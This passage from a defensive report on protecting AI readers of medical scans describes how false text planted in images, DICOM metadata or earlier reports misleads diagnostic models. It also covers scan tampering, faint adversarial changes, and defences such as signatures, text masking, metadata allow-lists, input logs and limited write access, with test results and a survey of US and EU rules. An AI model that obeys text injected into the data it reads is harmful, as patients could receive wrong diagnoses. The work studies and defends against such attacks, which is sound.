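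| Earlier scans | The same hospital or another one | Signature or logged hash | Judgements about change over time |
| Earlier reports and notes | Doctors, other hospitals, possibly a model | Author, date and version in the record | Background, after a first reading of the images |
| Reference cases | AI supplier or public collections | List of approved sources, hashes | Comparison with similar cases |
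| Results from other programs | Archive, measuring tools, other models | Repeating the query | The one question the program answers |
| Doctor's question | Logged-in user | Login | What the model looks for |
| Standing instructions | Hospital or AI supplier | Comparison with the approved version | Task, format, permissions |

The last column applies the principle of least privilege, which gives each person or program only the access its task requires. Security engineers normally apply it to logins and commands. Extending it to the contents of a prompt is a judgement based on the experiments with false labels and notes. No regulator or standards body appears to have set such limits on prompts.

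Telling the model about the limits won't enforce them. Instructions to give the image priority over the text barely helped in Restrepo and colleagues' tests, or in the tests with labelled pathology slides. Software outside the model can enforce some of the limits. An ordinary program can calculate a nodule's diameter, so the model never needs to handle the pixel size. The software can also withhold earlier reports until the model has read the images alone, then show the radiologist the model's answers from before and after it sees the reports. In Avelar's experiments, models tended to follow the most recent input, so a stored first answer would show whether a note had changed the model's answer. This arrangement still needs testing in a hospital.

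### Checks before the model runs

Separating networks addresses the simplest failure, in which a stranger or an infected office computer can reach the archive. The hospital puts its scanners, archive and AI server in separate network zones and allows only listed connections between them. Each machine then proves its identity with a certificate, since the caller names in a DICOM handshake don't prove it. FDA's guidance for manufacturers, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), describes authentication that relies only on handshakes without cryptography as inherently weak, because anyone who works out the expected behaviour can imitate it.

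Cawthra and colleagues built such a network in a laboratory, which shows that the parts can work together, but nobody has measured how much tampering it prevents. *Clinical AI in Radiology*, a review from March 2026, says strong authentication and encryption are especially important where AI tools connect to archives and patient records. An outside AI supplier is also another partner to supervise. For remote reading, Eichelberg and colleagues cite a requirement for one security policy that covers every partner, backed by contracts. Contracts and network zones do not stop an employee who has permission to change scans.

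A signature check catches changes made after the scanner signed the file. The conversion program is the right place for this check, because no later step has the original DICOM file. The check adds little time, since an ordinary computer can hash a 600-slice CT of about 315 megabytes in about a second.

*Deepfake Media Forensics*, a 2025 review, calls digital signatures "almost perfect" compared with detectors for fake images, but that applies to the mathematics. Routine hospital edits can also invalidate a signature, so a failed check is a reason to fetch the scanner's original but doesn't prove forgery. Until most scanners sign their images, the program also needs a rule for unsigned scans, such as labelling the model's answer "unverified".

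The FDA warns that these methods verify data integrity, not data validity. It therefore recommends checking that incoming data follow the expected format and, where appropriate, fall within safe limits. For a chest CT, a limit on pixel size would reject a value of 7 mm but miss a smaller error, such as 0.8 mm when the true size is 0.7 mm.

Masking deals with false words in the picture. *Devil in the Lens* (2026), a study of smart glasses and similar devices, tested software that found text in the camera's image, used a language model to score how suspicious each piece was, and blurred the most suspicious pieces before the main model received the image. The attacks' success rates fell on every model, in many cases by more than 80 per cent. The researchers caution that aggressive blurring may remove useful detail. On a scan, that detail could be the letter that marks the left side.

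CT should be easier to protect from added text than X-ray or ultrasound. Scanners usually store a CT slice's labels as metadata, and the viewer draws them over the picture, so the original slice should contain no text. A conversion program could stop if it finds any. For X-rays and ultrasound, the program would need a list of expected markers and would send any other text to a person to check.

Paul and colleagues tested a fuller safeguard on their skin-lesion agent. The software flagged a photograph if the lookup and the model disagreed, or if simple measurements of the picture looked unusual. It then asked the model again without the lookup result and withheld the answer if repeated attempts were inconsistent. They counted a wrong answer as confidently wrong if it came up in at least four of five attempts.

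| Version of the agent | Confidently wrong before | Confidently wrong after | Cases still answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup on the whole photograph | 38 | 16 | 82 |
| Lookup on the cropped lesion | 44 | 40 | 88 |

*Percentages on photographs with false text.*

The safeguard did little for the cropped version because the lookup and the model mostly made the same mistake, which raised no alarm. It also flagged about 7 per cent of unaltered photographs.

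Güler and colleagues showed that metadata can also carry false words. The conversion program can guard against this with an allow-list that passes on only a few named fields, each of which must contain a number, a date or a standard code, and drops all free text. A hospital can do this in its own software, but a doctor who uploads a picture to a public chatbot cannot control which hidden fields reach the model except by removing them first.

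Earlier notes are harder to filter because they are supposed to contain text about the diagnosis. *The Model Knows Better* (October 2026) studies medical systems in which several models confer. It compares defences against false notes, including a warning in the prompt, a classifier that spots injected text, and a separate model that finds and removes it. It also measures accuracy when the note is true. Without that measurement, a defence that made models ignore every note would look excellent. The study used written questions, so the results may not carry over to scans.

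### Logs, permissions and outside evidence

After a wrong diagnosis, a hospital may be unable to tell whether somebody altered the scan, the conversion went wrong or the model simply made a mistake. A log can separate these cases if it records, for every answer, the hashes of the source files and of the converted picture, the full prompt, the model's version and the conversion settings. An investigator can then compare them:

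- If the source file no longer matches its first recorded hash, the file has changed since then.
- If the source file matches but repeating the conversion gives a different picture, the conversion program is the place to look.
- If both match, the cause is the model, other text in the prompt, or something that happened before the first hash.

The hospital also has to keep the original files, because nobody can reconstruct a picture from its hash. Only the last program before the model can record exactly what the model received. A cloud service may shrink the picture or read hidden fields after the hospital has made its own log entry, so the supplier would have to keep a record of the final input or return it with the model's answer. The FDA recommends storing security logs off the device, where an intruder who controls the device can't easily edit them.

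Published designs come close to recording what a model received, but stop short of it. *Integrating medical imaging datasets with blockchain wallets* describes a system that logs every attempt to retrieve a scan, including refused ones, and saves each correction to a report as a new version linked to its origin. The system records who opened a scan, but not the data given to a model.

Hash logs would also help against a form of extortion that Renato Cuocolo, a radiologist at the University of Salerno, described at the congress in Vienna. Criminals could corrupt a small percentage of a hospital's files without revealing which ones. The hospital could use hashes stored on a separate machine to identify the corrupted files, but it would need backups to restore them.

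Limiting a model's write access prevents it from acting on a wrong answer. Brendan Kelly of Great Ormond Street Hospital proposed in Vienna that when an agent reads something, its permissions should drop to those of whoever wrote it. A model that had read a scan from a patient's own disc would have the patient's permissions, which don't include editing the hospital's record, but it could still show the doctor a draft.

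Kelly's rule works even when every text filter fails. But nobody can prove who made an unsigned scan, even one from the hospital's own archive, so applying the rule strictly would restrict the model on most scans today. In practice, a hospital might give the model its own account, which can create drafts labelled as machine-written but can't change or delete anything else. DICOM makes these limits hard to enforce, because a system allowed to search the archive can usually store files there too. A gateway would have to block the storage command.

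Akinci D'Antonoli also recommends first running a model in an isolated environment and simulating misuse to find out how it fails. Cuocolo wants radiologists to take part in such exercises. Both proposals are sensible, but neither author reports a trial, and a doctor who approves drafts without opening the images would lose much of the benefit.

Outside evidence covers errors that every reader of the same picture might share. Suppose one check misses a share a of altered scans and another misses a share b. If the two fail independently of each other,

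share missed by both = a × b

If two checks each miss 20 per cent of altered scans and fail independently, only 4 per cent of altered scans get past both. If they always fail on the same scans, 20 per cent get through and the second check adds nothing. Two models reading the same altered picture may fail on nearly the same scans. A model's stated confidence doesn't count as a second check. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, an October 2026 study, treats confidence as a property of the model when it has received legitimate data, and treats the integrity of that data as a separate matter.

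An earlier scan is the easiest evidence to check a suspect scan against, but a new patient has none, and someone with access to the archive might alter both scans. A repeat scan exposes the patient to more radiation, and should use a different scanner if the first one is under suspicion. A biopsy helps only if the tampering added a tumour to the scan.

| Control | Failure it addresses | Evidence so far |
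|---|---|---|
| Separated networks, authenticated connections | Strangers who reach the archive or alter scans in transit | Built in a laboratory; effect on tampering unmeasured |
| Signature check before conversion | Changes after signing | Software exists; untested with an AI reader |
| Masking or flagging text | False words in the picture | Tested on wearable cameras and skin photographs |
| Allow-list for metadata | False words in hidden fields | Proposed only |
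| Filtering notes | False reports and notes | Tested on written questions |
| Log of the model's exact input | Errors that nobody can trace | Proposed only; related designs log access |
| Limited write access | Wrong answers that become actions | Proposed only |
| Earlier scan, repeat scan, biopsy | Shared errors and changes before signing | Routine in medicine; untested as a defence for AI readers |

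### One chest CT with every check in place

Suppose a hospital has all these controls. The scanner signs each slice of a chest CT and a list of all the slices. The archive checks the signatures and logs the hashes. The conversion program checks the signatures again, makes the pictures, looks for text in them and passes on a few metadata fields. The model reads the pictures, then receives the earlier report and drafts its own. A radiologist opens the original slices in a separate viewer before approving the draft.

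| What goes wrong | Where the hospital would catch it | When it would still pass |
|---|---|---|
| A device on the network adds a nodule on the way to the archive | Signature check on arrival | The scanner doesn't sign, and there is no earlier scan |
| Somebody with an administrator's login removes a nodule from the stored scan | Signature check or hash log | The scanner doesn't sign, and staff accept the change as a correction |
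| Somebody deletes the slices that show a tumour | Signed list of slices | The software checks each slice but not the list |
| A compromised conversion program writes "benign" on the picture | Text check, if a separate program runs it on the final picture; radiologist's reading | The check covers only the original file, and the radiologist relies on the draft |
| The same program makes a faint adversarial change | Radiologist's reading; later, a repeat of the conversion | The radiologist relies on the draft, and nobody investigates |
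| The earlier report is false | Difference between the model's first and second answers | The first answer was already wrong |
| The technologist picks the wrong patient | Comparison with earlier scans | The patient has none, or the anatomy looks similar |
| Somebody alters the scan on the scanner, before it signs | Earlier scan, or a repeat on another machine | A new patient's nodule has disappeared, so nobody looks further |

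The last row is the hardest case to detect because every signature and hash is valid and both the model and the radiologist see a clear lung. The patient goes home, and only symptoms or a later scan for another reason would raise doubt.

If a hospital doesn't use digital signatures, the earliest reference for checking a scan is the hash made on arrival. That hash can't be used to detect changes made before then, so connections that check for changes in transit matter much more. Comparing the scan with earlier ones also matters more, but it helps only if a person or program does it.

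### What the rules require

Several of the main American and European rules require, in general terms, protection against alteration, but none requires hospitals to sign their scans or to keep a checkable record of where each one came from.

| Rule or guidance | Status | Integrity of images | Provenance of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA Security Rule | In force | Protection from improper alteration required; method left open | Not required |
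| Proposed revision of that rule | Final version projected for July 2027 | Stricter technical safeguards | No signing requirement known |
| US section 524B | In force | General cybersecurity duties for manufacturers | Not required |
| FDA guidance | Final since 3 February 2026; not binding | Recommends verifying all incoming data | Recommends verifying that data come from a trusted source |
| ACR and SIIM white paper | Published August 2025; voluntary | General safeguards | No signing among the reported recommendations |
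| NIST SP 1800-24 | Published 2020; voluntary | Example of a secured archive | Not required |
| EU medical device regulation | In force | General IT security duties | Not required |
| EU AI Act | Duties for AI in medical devices not yet in force | Resilience against manipulated inputs | Logs, and marks on artificial images |

The HIPAA Security Rule comes closest to giving American hospitals a duty to protect data integrity. eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards* requires them to have policies and procedures that protect electronic health information from improper alteration or destruction, and to record and examine activity in their systems. The same duties apply to business associates, such as an AI supplier that processes scans for a hospital.

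However, an electronic mechanism to confirm that nobody has altered the data is only "addressable". An organisation must assess whether such a mechanism is reasonable. If it decides not to use one, it must document why and adopt an equivalent measure where that is reasonable. Health.mil's *Info Paper Integrity Standards* (2014), from the US military health system, gives checksums and digital signatures as examples of acceptable methods and says organisations may choose others. A hospital can therefore comply without signing its scans, provided it can justify its approach.

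HHS proposed revising the rule in *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HIPAA Security Rule Proposed Changes in 2025* (2025), the revision would abolish the "addressable" category, so a technical check for alteration would probably become compulsory. The law firm also thinks the proposal may go too far in requiring encryption almost everywhere. Mondaq's *HHS Proposes Major Revisions to HIPAA Security Rule* lists further requirements, including separated networks, multifactor authentication and a map of how data move through the organisation, which would have to show where scans go to an AI model.

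HHS has moved the projected date for its revised HIPAA Security Rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified it from "final rule stage" to "long term actions", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026). The proposal drew nearly 5,000 comments, Fierce Healthcare reports in *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. In November, the EHR Association, which represents makers of electronic health records, complained in *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) that the proposal tells organisations to follow "authoritative sources" on encryption and passwords without naming any. Its members would have to build to those standards. The current rule stays in effect, as HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule NPRM* confirms. The update that Hughes (2026) reports in *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps*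 is a separate change to the Privacy Rule and deals with access to records.

Congress enacted Section 524B of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022, according to Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025). It applies to manufacturers of devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA interprets the internet condition broadly, so a USB or network port is enough. The manufacturer must submit a plan for handling vulnerabilities, provide updates and patches, and list the software components in the product. A hospital could use that list to check whether its film printer contains the DCMTK toolkit, but not to find out where an image came from.

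The law applies when a manufacturer asks FDA to authorise a device. Software that only stores or forwards images generally needs no such application, so the law may not cover it. FDA's guidance goes further than the law on integrity, recommending that devices verify that all incoming data hasn't been modified in transit or at rest, and confirm that information comes from a known and trusted source. Read literally, this means an AI reader should check every scan before analysing it. The guidance isn't binding, and it doesn't specify DICOM signatures.

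The most specific American advice for radiology departments is *Protecting Radiology Data and Devices Against Cybersecurity Threats* (Chen, Desjardins and colleagues, August 2025), a white paper from two professional bodies, the American College of Radiology (ACR) and SIIM, the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. Four of its authors presented it at SIIM's 2026 meeting, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026). AuntMinnie's *White paper endorsed by ACR, SIIM stresses cybersecurity* reports that it is meant to replace a 2019 practice parameter and recommends encryption, backups, firewalls, closing unused ports and allowing only approved applications. Radiology Business' *5 takeaways from new ACR, Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine cybersecurity* adds that departments using AI and cloud storage should monitor for adversarial threats.

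The recommendations focus on keeping a department running during an attack. That is reasonable, given that ransomware accounted for an estimated 71 per cent of the incidents that disrupted patient care in the EU in 2024, according to Healthcare in Europe. SIIM's *Protecting Radiology Data and Devices Against Cybersecurity Threats*, a page about a webinar on the recommendations, also lists data integrity among the things at risk. At the 2026 meeting, Reza Forghani, one of the authors, warned against loading patients' discs and USB drives into a hospital's system without rigorously checking them.

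NIST SP 1800-24, a guide by Cawthra and colleagues, describes one way to secure an archive with commercially available products, but hospitals don't have to follow it.

The EU medical device regulation (2017/745) requires manufacturers to take information security into account when they develop software and to state the IT security measures the software needs, including protection against unauthorised access. The regulation has no specific rule on signing images.

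The EU's AI Act (2024/1689) is the only one of these laws to name the attacks on models. Developers of high-risk systems must take measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model give wrong results. The systems must also record events automatically. Most diagnostic AI that needs an outside body's approval as a medical device counts as high-risk. The act set August 2027 as the start date for these duties for AI in medical devices, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to August 2028. A separate article requires companies that offer image generators to mark their output as artificial in a machine-readable way. These marks help identify images from services that comply, but a forger can use a model that adds none.

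Medical device rules apply to products that companies sell for a medical purpose, so a doctor who pastes a CT slice into a general-purpose chatbot may be using a model that no device regulator has assessed for reading scans. In the United States, HIPAA still applies to the doctor's hospital, so it is largely up to the hospital to decide whether to allow this and what to check first.
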